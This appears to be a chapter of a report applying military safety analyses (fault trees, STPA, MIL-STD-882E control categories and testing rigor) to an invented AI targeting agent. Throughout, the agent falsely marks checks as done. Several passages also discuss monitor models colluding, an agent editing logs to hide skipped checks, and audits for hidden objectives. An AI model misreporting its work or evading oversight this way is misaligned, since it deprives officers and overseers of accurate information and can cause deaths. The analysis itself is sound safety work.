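An analyst who has no rate for an event can often break it down into smaller events that have rates. To help, the FAA sorts software errors into seven classes, such as calculation, data and logic, and gives examples such as a wrong sign or a missing test condition. In its sample fault tree for an engine that will not shut down, "software or computing system error" breaks down into events such as a logic error, a failed sensor and the loss of a backup battery.

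Nobody can draw up a similar list for the agent's false marks, which come from billions of parameters acting together. The analyst could write "training rewarded the shortcut" or "the agent lost track of its steps" under them, but these are guesses, and no one can count how often each occurs. The FAA's symbols include one for an "undeveloped event", which the analyst doesn't break down further because there is no need to or because resources or information are lacking. That is the right symbol for a disposition, but using it doesn't give the analyst a number.

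Leaving fault trees out altogether seems too strict for the targeting agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets the method aside because it traces harm to the failure of individual parts and assumes that a clear event triggers the harm. But the branch for the agent's false marks contains no broken part, and its logic is still sound. A NASA software engineering handbook also recommends fault trees for finding how errors, "or even normal functioning of the system", can lead to hazards.

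### Setting the unknown event to 1

The US Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) instructs analysts to give a software error in a fault tree a probability of 1 unless they have analysis or other assurance to support a lower number.

For the targeting agent, this means assuming that every nomination has a false mark. The probability of a fatal strike is then 1 × 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 2,000, for each nomination. At 18,250 nominations a year, we would expect about 9 mishaps a year. That clearly fits level A, Frequent, so the risk assessment code is 1A and the risk is High.

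The result would be the same whether the agent falsified one mark in fifty or none. It wouldn't change if the brigade bought a perfect database either, because an OR gate with one input at 1 outputs 1 whatever the probabilities of the other causes. The convention does prevent claims of safety that have no evidence behind them. But "Frequent" here means only that nobody has shown the probability to be lower, and every untested model in the same role would get the same rating.

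The Department of Defense lets analysts give software failures a probability below 1 in a fault tree if they can support it with sound engineering and statistical judgment, analysis and evidence, though it concedes that assigning such probabilities "is not a mature discipline." It reports that several programs give a statistical weight to each safety task, such as tracing safety functions through the design or testing a fix for a known failure mechanism, and lower the software's failure probability as they complete each task.

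These weights are a poor way to get a number for a disposition, because they reflect how much work the engineers did, and much of that work is examining code that has no flaw to find. A rate measured in a propensity test is a better replacement for the 1.

The tree can help set a target for such a test. If the brigade would tolerate at most one wrongful fatal strike in ten years, and the other numbers are right, the agent's false marks would have to be rarer than about 1 in 91. The program could write that figure into a requirement before anyone knew the model's actual rate.

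When the software's probability of failure is set to 1, the probability of a mishap depends on the people and hardware around it. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) works through several small trees, assuming that an operator errs 1 time in 1,000 and a piece of hardware fails 1 time in 10,000. If a mishap required both a software failure and an operator error, its probability was 1 in 1,000, the same as the operator's error rate. With two independent hardware safeguards instead of the operator, it was 1 in 100 million. Smith did these calculations to check how much control the software has, because if a mishap is still certain, only the software can prevent it.

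If the brigade's officer were as reliable as Smith's operator, the expected number of mishaps would fall from about 9 a year to about 1, without anyone having learned anything new about the agent.

So the officer's error rate deserves at least as much scrutiny as the agent's, and a single value for it is hard to defend. An officer who kept finding false marks would soon stop trusting the agent's marks and might well catch 99 false ones in 100, while one who had approved hundreds of sound nominations would have little reason to doubt the next. Suppose the agent falsifies only 1 mark in 50, and a trusting officer misses 9 false marks in 10. The agent would then produce 365 false marks a year. The officer would approve about 329 of them, and about 16 of those would end in a fatal strike.

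That is much worse than the 9 from the supposed worst case. Setting the software to 1 is therefore conservative only if the number for the officer is conservative too.

### Copies of one model fail together

The officer's trust links two events that the tree treats as separate. This problem is worse when several safeguards use the same model. The FAA advises analysts to choose contributing events that are independent. It also lists finding common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, as one of the benefits of a fault tree.

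Suppose the brigade adds a second agent to audit the first one's marks. If each agent got 1 nomination in 50 wrong, independently of the other, both would be wrong about 1 in 2,500. But if the auditor is a copy of the same model, it has the same parameters and training, so it may well skip a slow check in the same situations as the first agent and accept the claim. If the auditor fails in half of the cases where the first agent does, both are wrong about 1 nomination in 100, which is 25 times as often. If it fails in all of them, the audit catches none of the first agent's errors.

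In Smith's example of a fault tree for a fictitious launching system, an accidental launch had a probability of about 1 in a million when the software events were assigned a probability of 1. Lowering that to 1 in 10 made the launch about 270,000 times less likely. Such a large drop suggests that the tree multiplies the probabilities of several software events as if they were independent. If copies of one language model caused all of these events, they might all fail on the same occasions, and the true improvement could be as little as tenfold.

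Using a different supplier's model as the auditor should help, although the two models may still have similar weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues, who pieced together a typical AI developer's safeguards from public documents, list collusion between a model and its monitor among the risks that developers already recognize. It could arise because both are advanced models of similar design. In experiments, agents have also picked up cheating from their teammates, so a failure that begins in one model may spread to another.

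Shared causes can also lie outside the models. At the developer that Carlucci and colleagues describe, one set of policies determines what the coding agent may do, how closely people review its work and what triggers an alert. Staff under pressure to go faster tend to loosen all of these together, each time for a sensible reason, and eventually the same problem can pass through every safeguard. In a brigade, an order to speed up targeting might similarly lead the staff to shorten the agent's instructions, ignore minor alerts and give the officer less time per form in the same week.

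The independence assumption also fails across a fleet. Brakes on army trucks mostly wear out one at a time, so the first few failures can warn everyone else. If a supplier's update makes false marks more common, every command post that installs it gets the same change, perhaps on the same day. The expected number of mishaps across the fleet is still the sum of the expected numbers for each post, but the mishaps may cluster before anyone responds to the first one by withdrawing the update.

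### STPA on the same agent

In the early 2000s, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed that safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how people, machines and organizations control one another. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) recounts that older methods treated an accident as a chain of component failures and human errors, an approach that worked less well once complex software became common. Leveson and John Thomas then developed STPA from her view of safety. It has four steps, which analysts can repeat as the design changes.

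Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders want to prevent, and hazards, the system states that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. For the targeting agent, the main loss is the death of friendly soldiers or civilians. One hazard, already in the hazard record, is a wrongly marked nomination in front of the officer. Another is a weapon aimed at a location that nobody has confirmed. A loss doesn't have to be physical, so the commander could add calling off a sound attack because of a false report, a loss that the standard's severity table leaves out.

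The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. The commander directs the officer. The officer approves a nomination, rejects it or orders another look. The agent queries the no-strike list, redirects the drone and marks the nominations. Each controller acts on a "process model", its picture of the process it controls, which may be wrong. In the brigade's case, the diagram shows that the officer's only information about the checks is the mark, which is a weakness because the agent itself writes the mark. The logs would show whether the checks were done, but nobody who makes decisions receives them.

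In the third step, analysts ask when each command would be dangerous. Mutuel describes four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table gives an invented example of each for the targeting agent.

| Type | Unsafe control action | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not query the no-strike list | A clinic next to the target joined the list that morning |
| Provided | The agent marks the nomination as verified | It has not run both checks |
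| Wrong time or order | The agent marks the nomination before the drone's picture arrives | The picture shows that the enemy has gone |
| Wrong duration | The agent ends the drone's watch as soon as it has its picture | The officer takes 20 minutes to decide, and a family drives up in the meantime |

In the last example, the agent's mark was true, because it had queried the list and obtained a fresh picture, and the officer decided within the 30 minutes that the rule allows. The danger comes from the rule itself, which treats a place as confirmed for half an hour after the drone has stopped observing it. An analyst who built a fault tree around false marks would probably have missed this cause, although it is easy to add to the tree once someone has thought of it.

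The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe one could fail to have its effect. The agent might mark a nomination without running the checks because training rewarded finished forms, or because the video link dropped and it mistook an old picture for a new one. The officer might order another look, but the order might go to a drone that is out of fuel. Analysts derive requirements from these scenarios. For instance, the brigade could require the drone to stay over the target until the officer decides.

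Analysts can therefore apply STPA to a disposition without deciding whether it is a fault. They need to know only that the agent could make a false mark and what would follow if it did. But STPA does not estimate how likely any of the four situations in the table is.

### How the Army fits STPA to the standard

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which certifies equipment as safe for soldiers, has identified STPA as a technique for evaluating AI systems. In the office's briefing, Mutuel presents the four steps of STPA alongside the eight elements of MIL-STD-882E. The steps identify losses and hazards in their operational context, the unsafe control actions that lead to those hazards, and the causes of those actions, and finally produce requirements and test cases.

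These results are most useful for identifying hazards, choosing mitigation measures and verifying that the measures work. They help much less with assessing risk because they include no probabilities, so a program that used STPA alone would have a much better list of hazards but couldn't assign a complete risk assessment code to any of them.

The Army uses STPA mainly because the usual analyses divide the work among specialists in hardware, software, cybersecurity and human factors. A false mark would concern several of these specialists at once. The software team would see a model that runs correctly, and the human-factors team would see a legible form. Mutuel recommends STPA for dangers that do not result from failures, for the effects of doctrine, training and culture, and for side effects of connecting systems.

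Mutuel's worked example is a reconnaissance aircraft and the drones it would operate with. The stakeholder list includes the tactical commander in the command post, mission planners, drone operators, scouts on the ground and noncombatants. It excludes the enemy, whose losses the Army does not want to prevent. When the office applied the method to the Army's planned family of helicopters, it found missing interfaces between systems and produced test cases that crossed the boundaries between the usual specialties.

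Mutuel nevertheless concludes that methods like STPA "carve an avenue but not a complete solution". Existing hazard analyses may be badly suited to AI systems whose use is flexible and uncertain, and policies to guide a replacement take time to write. The quality of an STPA also depends heavily on the team. Mutuel wants the team to include operators, maintainers, engineers and trainers, along with a facilitator and some members who have done an STPA before.

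A team like that probably couldn't finish within the 30 days that the Pentagon now allows for fielding a new model. When Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to an AI system for injecting insulin, the lead author met monthly with researchers for eight months. But much of the work could be reused when a supplier replaced the model in the targeting agent, because the officer, the drone, the no-strike list and most of the control structure would remain. The team could concentrate on whether the new release made any of the unsafe control actions more likely, which testers would examine.

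### What STPA has found in advanced AI systems

Several groups have tried STPA on AI outside the military. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three very different systems: a simple statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, the insulin injector, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the concepts and steps carried over but needed adapting where a system was opaque, acted autonomously or produced complex outputs. None of the three was a language-model agent, which would probably need all of those adaptations.

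Two later studies focused on loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) tabulates ways this could happen in a simple loop where people oversee a process that contains an AI. It stresses that an AI may create a hazard even when it works exactly as its developers trained it.

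Barrett and colleagues' main example is similar to the command post example. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag plans for a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowd, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. Barrett and colleagues then looked for unsafe control actions by the people in charge, not by the agent. Those people might fail to withdraw a bad agent, update a good one needlessly and cause new errors, withdraw a bad one too late, or put it back into service wrongly believing it is now safe.

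In one loss scenario for a needless update, the overseers add a keyword to the agent's instructions so that it will catch more threats. Nobody can predict how the change will interact with everything else the agent has learned, and the agent begins to flag far too much or becomes less accurate overall. In another scenario, the overseers sample the agent's decisions but miscalculate its error rate. A brigade that edited the targeting agent's instructions to stop false marks could run into either problem.

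Barrett and colleagues analyze only one kind of control loop during normal operation, and they exclude groups of agents and models that change their own training. They don't try to solve alignment, and they note that no method, including STPA, can guarantee that analysts find every hazard. Their example is hypothetical, so it shows that STPA can generate plausible scenarios but not that those scenarios happen.

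Carlucci and colleagues did a more detailed analysis of an AI developer that uses its own model to write code. They identified six losses, eight hazards and three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the coding agent. They found 22 ways in which seven control actions could be unsafe, such as the safety team shutting down the agent only after it has done harm. They then used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they reduced to roughly 30 general types.

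Many of those types involve neither a malicious model nor a broken part. In some, the safety team sees the problem, but its approval process takes too long. In others, a reviewer trusts the agent because its past work was good, or everyone assumes that somebody else is checking. In another type, which closely matches the false mark, an agent has learned to value finishing the task over waiting for complete information.

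Two of the eight hazards apply directly to the targeting agent. One is that only automated components filter the information before it reaches a person, as with the mark the officer sees. The other is that the agent works faster than people can detect and correct its errors. According to the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, people review an agent's action about 30 minutes after it happens. If the brigade compared marks with logs on that schedule, the officer would often have approved a strike before anyone noticed that a check was missing.

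Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents rather than observing a real company, and they say they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. They add that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly reach different results. A safety official can best use the scenarios as a list of things to investigate.

Carlucci and colleagues also refuse to rank the hazards or estimate their likelihood, because the public record lacks the data and any estimate would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding." They considered a numerical model of loss of control but rejected it because there is no accepted way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to calculate a rate, and they think propensity tests are too immature to make up for this.

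That argument is strong for catastrophic loss of control but weaker for a narrow event such as a false mark, which is a single, well-defined step. False marks may happen many times a month, and the logs show each one, so the brigade could count them. Until it did, STPA would have given it several new requirements and a better account of the causes, but the targeting agent's initial risk assessment code would still have only a 1 for severity and no letter for probability.

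## Rating how much control the model has

Like the targeting agent, most software lacks a failure history from which to estimate risk, and MIL-STD-882E provides a way to assess it without one. In Section 4.4, the Department of Defense acknowledges that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and that historical data cannot supply it. Software is usually specific to one application, so there is no comparable group in which to count failures.

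This reasoning only partly fits a language model. The same model may run in thousands of applications, so it has a long history of use. But the rate of false marks changes with the situation, so its record in an insurance office might be of little use for predicting its rate in a brigade.

The standard rates software by the severity of the mishap and the degree of control the software has, rather than by a failure rate. This suits dispositions well because an analyst has to know what the agent can operate and what would stop it, but not why or how often it skips checks. The rating also gives some protection against undiscovered tendencies, because it depends on the agent's authority rather than on a list of its faults.

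### The five categories and the index

The software control categories run from 1 to 5, and a lower number means more control.

| Software control category | What the software does | What can stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause a mishap | Nothing that is sure to detect the error and intervene in time |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information that requires an operator to take a set action immediately | For hardware, independent safety mechanisms that have time to act; for a display, only the operator's prompt action |
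| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
| 4 Influential | Produces safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions | No operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies or carries safety-significant information | Not applicable |

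The analyst combines the category with the severity of the mishap to find the software criticality index.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **4** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **5** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets how thoroughly engineers must analyze and test the software, with 1 as the most demanding level. The Department of Defense states that the table is "not an assessment of risk", although it looks like the risk matrix. A targeting agent that made one false mark in a million would have the same index as an agent that made one in fifty.

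A Serious risk can also go with an undemanding index. Suppose a tool estimates the weight of crates for a loading crew, and its bad estimates often cause back strains that keep someone off work for a day. The mishap is Marginal and Frequent, so the risk is Serious. But the tool only provides information to the crew, so it falls in category 4, and a Marginal mishap in that category has an index of 4.

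### Four uses of one model

The same model could fall almost anywhere in these tables. The uses below are all invented.

| Use | Worst mishap | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes the brigade's newsletters | None | 5 | 5 |
| Advises an officer on targets | Catastrophic | 3 with several independent safeguards, otherwise 2 | 2 or 1 |
| Loads coordinates into a howitzer's computer, after which the crew must fire | Catastrophic | 3 with several independent safeguards, otherwise 2 | 2 or 1 |
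| Launches interceptors at incoming rockets without waiting for anyone | Catastrophic | 1, or 2 if an independent system has time to stop it | 1 |

The summarizer is in category 5 because of what it summarizes. If the staff also gave it patrol reports, it might leave out a line about friendly scouts moving into a village. Category 5 excludes software that carries safety-significant data, so the summarizer would then belong in the same category as the adviser on targets. Leaving it in category 5 would be an easy mistake to make and a serious one, because software with an index of 5 needs no safety analysis.

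The standard's definitions rule out category 4 for the adviser, even though it only influences a decision. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. Information that could get someone killed is "safety-critical", the term used in category 3. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper from the Navy's safety engineers, likewise treats category 3 as the lowest level of control available to such software when the hazard is catastrophic. Someone arguing for a lower rating could point out that the index table has a cell for category 4 and Catastrophic, which would never be used under this reading. But the definitions are mandatory, so the stricter reading seems right.

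An adviser without several independent safeguards doesn't fit any category exactly, because it controls no hardware and the officer's response isn't a predetermined action. Category 2 is the closest match, because only one person's response can keep an error from leading to the mishap. For a Catastrophic mishap, Categories 1 and 2 give the same index.

Rating an advisory system is especially important because other policies may not cover it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover AI that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They attribute the limited scrutiny of these systems to a flawed presumption that human judgment remains intact.

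For the howitzer, category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards as well as a crew to complete the command. A crew that fires whenever coordinates appear on the screen isn't such a safeguard, because it completes the command without checking it.

The Army aviation safety office uses a separate scale for AI, which runs from assisting a person, through decisions that a person can override, to decisions that nobody can override. In 2024, Mutuel expected requests to field systems at every level except the last. But the ability to override software can be of very little use. If an interceptor has to launch within four seconds, an officer may have an override button but no time to find out whether to press it. MIL-STD-882E would still put the interceptor agent in category 1, despite the button. Mutuel's office has started to adapt its own criteria for software control to AI.

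### The nominations and the drone

The targeting agent needs two ratings because it drafts nominations and redirects a drone. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the military services' software safety authorities, calls for a separate index for each software function rather than one for the whole program.

The nominations fall under the adviser's case. The mishap is Catastrophic, so the software criticality index is 2 if the brigade has the safeguards that category 3 requires, and 1 if it doesn't.

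The agent controls the drone directly, since no one approves a new route before the drone turns. If an airspace controller sees each route and has time to block it, the function is in category 2. If nobody is watching, it is in category 1. The index also depends on severity. If the drone could hit a crewed helicopter, the index is 1 in either category. If it could only fall in an empty field, the severity depends on the drone's price. The index for a $2 million drone is 2 with the controller and 1 without, and the index for a $500,000 drone is 3 either way.

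Moving a camera drone around could therefore require more scrutiny than nominating people to shell. The drone's index is 1 if it shares its airspace with helicopters, while the nominations get an index of 2 if the brigade claims category 3 for them. This ranking makes sense only if the safeguards on the nominations are real.

### The pressure to claim category 3

Programs have a strong reason to claim those safeguards. An index of 1 requires an analysis of the code, which Nagy and Sivapragasam think would probably be impossible to complete for a machine-learning function. They find that using AI does not change a function's severity, category or index. They therefore recommend aiming for category 3 where the hazard is catastrophic. They warn that category 3 is harder to reach because the AI may be the only part of a system that reviews the data.

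Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, describe how designers can avoid a code check by adding a person to the function, which lowers its "autonomy" and its criticality. In their example, two robots deliver hazardous packages, and giving a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophe. A vision model identifies the recipient, but a person sees the same image and can cancel the delivery.

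In that example, the person adds safety because someone who knows the recipient's face can judge the match without the model's help. Nagy and Miller warn that final approval is "meaningless" when the user lacks the knowledge to judge. The officer who receives a nomination is close to that position, with only the agent's own mark to go on, so the officer's approval adds little safety.

Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, which is more than "a human in the loop". One officer isn't enough, however attentive. A second copy of the model would probably miss many of the same errors, as the fault tree showed, and an officer who relies on the agent's mark isn't independent of the agent either.

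Each hazardous condition must also have several safeguards. Suppose the brigade adds two that don't involve the model: a staff section checks the no-strike list again, and the howitzer's computer rejects any location on its own copy of the list. These could stop a strike on a listed clinic, but neither would help if the enemy had left a building and a family had moved in. That condition needs different safeguards, such as ordinary software that checks the log for a recent picture and a forward observer who confirms the target. The nominations belong in category 2 until the brigade has covered both conditions.

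Even then, the safeguards cover only the conditions that someone has defined. If the model had an unknown tendency, such as confusing two villages with similar names in long conversations, the brigade might have no safeguard against it. The case for assigning category 3 is therefore weaker for a general-purpose model than for a program with one narrow job.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

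Whether the officer counts as even one safeguard depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to do nothing because the system gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then got advice from a source described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, they could check it against a guide.

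When the AI gave wrong advice in those rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, experience with AI and attitudes toward it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap, but their experiment could not establish this. They also surveyed the two groups at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

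Even the cadets' rate is about 1 in 12, while the fault tree for the targeting agent is based on an officer missing only 1 false mark in 100. If the agent made 365 false marks a year and the officer missed 1 in 12, about 30 would get through. If 1 in 20 of those approvals led to a death, there would be about three fatal strikes every two years.

A real officer might well do worse than the cadets, because the officer can't see whether the agent queried the no-strike list, whereas the cadets could see the aircraft themselves. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, and an officer who doesn't order another look because the form seems complete is arguably making one.

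The cadets changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst. They changed them more often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent), although the advice was equally accurate. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. So if the brigade announced that its agent had passed a demanding safety analysis, officers might catch fewer of the remaining false marks.

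The best evidence against automation bias comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. Schneier (2026) reprints its abstract in *AI for Military Support*, and Shereshevsky (2026), who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, recounts the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

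This is a good reason not to assume that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But a reluctant officer won't necessarily spot false nominations. An officer who distrusted the agent and rejected a third of its nominations at random would still approve about two-thirds of the false ones. The reluctance also disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the agent writes the entire nomination form, which contains plenty of detail.

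Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials. This may not show strong aversion, because their total number of trials is about as large as the number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore probably includes many rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Other experiments had mixed results. The Australian Army Research Centre tested participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, and concluded that people may not always consider an AI tool's data at all. The Houston Herald reported on an experiment in which people reversed their first identification of a target in about 58 percent of cases when an AI disagreed. That figure isn't directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3 percent, which counts only switches to wrong advice.

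Because these results are so mixed, a program can't use a general figure for how well a human checks a model. It seems best not to count the officer as an independent safeguard until the program has measured how many false marks officers catch on that form at a realistic pace. The brigade could plant a few known false marks in its exercises. These would have to be rare, because officers who expected one on every tenth form would be unusually alert. If officers missed many of them, the nominations should stay in category 2 unless the brigade had enough other safeguards.

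Nagy and Sivapragasam's concern about code analysis suggests that this rule could be impractical. It would give many targeting advisers an index of 1, and programs might then be unable to complete the required work on useful systems. This is a real drawback, but a program can avoid it by adding safeguards that don't depend on the model. Counting a trusting officer as a safeguard would also make the index less demanding, but it wouldn't reduce the danger.

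### A new permission, the same disposition

The category can change overnight while the model stays exactly the same. In each row below, the invented agent skips one check in fifty.

| What the agent may do | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Write a history of past operations for the archive | 5 | 5 |
| Draft nominations, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 3 | 2 |
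| Draft nominations and also correct typing errors in the logs and the no-strike list | 2 | 1 |
| Fire on a target at once, without approval | 1 | 1 |

The permission to correct typing errors is the easiest to overlook, because it gives the agent no new power over a weapon. But the software that confirms a fresh picture relies on the logs, and both the staff section and the howitzer's computer rely on the no-strike list. If the agent can edit the logs and the list, a mistaken correction could delete a clinic from the list and defeat both safeguards that protect it. Those safeguards are then no longer independent of the agent, so the function no longer qualifies for category 3. An agent that tends to work around restrictions would be more dangerous still, since it could remove the evidence that a check was missing.

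A program could easily miss such a change. The standard calls for reassessing every control category when older software becomes part of a larger set of connected systems, and its life-cycle element covers changes to interfaces and software. An administrator who ticks a box in a settings menu may not think of that as changing an interface or software. The hazard record for the targeting agent applies only to its current instructions and tools, so a new permission should trigger a review of the rating even if the supplier hasn't changed the model.

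Removing a permission can have the opposite effect. If the agent could only suggest a route and a pilot had to fly it, the drone function could move from category 1 to category 3. For that, the pilot would need an independent view of the other air traffic, and at least one more safeguard, such as a collision-avoidance system, would also have to be able to prevent a crash.

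## The analysis and testing the standard demands

Until the brigade has enough independent safeguards, the targeting agent's nominations have a software criticality index of 1, which requires the most demanding level of rigor. A level of rigor is the depth and breadth of analysis and testing that engineers need to be confident that a safety-significant function will perform as required. The table shows the minimum analysis and testing for each index, and the risk level a program must record for the software if it omits any of it.

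| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Recorded risk if work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not applicable |

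According to Appendix B, the standard's advisory appendix on software, an index of 1 means that the program has to put more resources into analysis and testing, not that the design is unacceptable. A program may tailor the table, but the appendix advises that the tailored version should require at least as much work. The brigade therefore couldn't drop code analysis just because its supplier won't hand over any code.

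The four kinds of analysis match the steps people follow to write ordinary software: deciding what it should do, dividing it into parts, working out how each part will do its job, and writing the code. Nobody builds a language model's behavior in that order. One question that Nagy and Sivapragasam list for the Navy's weapon safety office is what it means to analyze the architecture, design or code of a neural network when even the developer has only a limited understanding of how it works.

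### Requirements and architecture

Requirements analysis carries over best. The brigade has already written a requirement that the agent mark a nomination as verified only after a query and a fresh picture. Engineers can check whether this requirement covers every relevant hazard and whether it conflicts with any others. For example, if another requirement gives the agent 10 minutes to finish each nomination but a new picture takes 15, the agent can't meet both. It could appear to meet them by falsely marking the nomination as verified.

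The closest document developers offer is a behavior specification, which describes how their models should act. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are public examples. An analyst can compare these with the brigade's own requirements. A general commitment to honesty would support the rule about marks, while a general instruction to finish tasks without bothering the user could work against it. But a behavior specification describes the developer's aims for all its customers. It won't set a maximum rate of false marks, and an analyst can't tell from reading it whether the training worked.

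"Architecture" could mean two things here. One is the arrangement of the model, the no-strike list, the drone, the logs and the officer in the targeting system. The brigade chose that arrangement and can analyze it without the supplier's help. If the program has already done an STPA, the control structure diagram covers much of that analysis.

Suppliers often keep the network's architecture, the number and arrangement of its layers, secret. But even a complete diagram would show almost nothing about the disposition, because two networks with the same architecture and different training could differ greatly in how often they make false marks.

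### Design and code

The detailed design of ordinary software describes how each part works. For a disposition, the closest equivalent is the training process, meaning the text the model learned from, the tasks it attempted and the rules for scoring its attempts. An analyst who read the scoring rules for the invented convoy agent could have predicted its false reports before running any tests. Buyers of commercial models rarely see these rules.

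Instead, developers release new models with system cards that summarize how they trained the models, what they tested and what weaknesses they found. If a system card reports that a model sometimes claims work it hasn't done, the analyst has good reason to add that behavior to the hazard record as a causal factor. The analyst can also check whether the card covers the exact release that the brigade will use, and whether the developer tested the model with tools or only in conversation. But the developer chose the tests and decided what to publish, and the brigade's instructions and tools may change the model's behavior.

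Some developers also run alignment audits, in which investigators search a model for unwanted dispositions, including any it might hide. Their findings depend partly on their access to the model. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data discovered the objective, while the team that could only send the model queries did not. A brigade that uses a closed commercial model would usually have only query access as well.

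Code analysis is the hardest to translate. Nagy and Sivapragasam doubt that anyone could complete it for a learned function. They explain that an index of 1 calls for modified condition/decision coverage or an equivalent. To achieve this coverage, engineers run enough tests to show that each condition in the code can, by itself, change the outcome of its decision. Suppose ordinary software sets the "verified" mark if the log contains both a query and a picture less than 30 minutes old. Three tests are enough: one that meets both conditions, one that lacks only the query, and one in which only the picture is too old.

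Engineers could do the same for the program that runs the model, but that program mostly multiplies numbers and contains few such decisions. A handful of requests might cover nearly all of them without revealing anything about false marks. Whether the model skips a check depends on its parameters, which contain no written conditions for engineers to test one by one. Engineers also cannot try every possible input. According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, testing every input is possible in theory for some machine-learning designs, but the computing time makes it nearly impossible even for small systems.

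The closest substitute is interpretability research, which tries to work out what the activity inside a network represents. A developer might find a pattern that appears when a model reports work it hasn't done, and use it to trigger an alarm. This would be valuable evidence, but an interpretability study covers only the patterns that researchers looked for and recognized, whereas a code review can cover every line. Outside analysts also can't repeat the study on a closed model, because the supplier doesn't release the parameters they would need.

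### Testing a model from the outside

Safety-specific testing doesn't require any access to the inside of the model. Appendix B even suggests input and output testing for off-the-shelf products. Several of its other suggestions would also work for the targeting agent:

- **Failure modes and effects testing.** Engineers cut the drone's video link or make the no-strike list stop responding, and see whether the agent still marks the check as done.
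- **Out-of-bounds testing.** They give the agent impossible coordinates, or a picture with a time stamp in the future.
- **Full regression testing.** They repeat every test after each change, including each new release from the supplier.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so passing a test once doesn't prove much. Engineers have to run each test many times and count the failures.

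The test material also has to be new to the model. According to Courtney, the Pentagon's manual for testing AI requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. This is hard to establish when a model was trained on an enormous collection of text that its supplier won't list. The brigade's safest option is probably to write its own scenarios after the supplier finishes training the model, and keep them private.

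New releases can be harder to assess when the software is a language model. The U.S. Army's *The Safe Advantage* lists questions for the developer's software safety engineer to answer once the scope of a release is clear, including whether the changes introduce new hazards or new causes, and whether someone has assigned a control category, an index and level-of-rigor tasks to the changed software. An engineer who knows which lines of code changed can answer most of these questions without running tests. When a supplier retrains a model, the engineer may have to rerun the tests to find out whether it has a new hazard cause.

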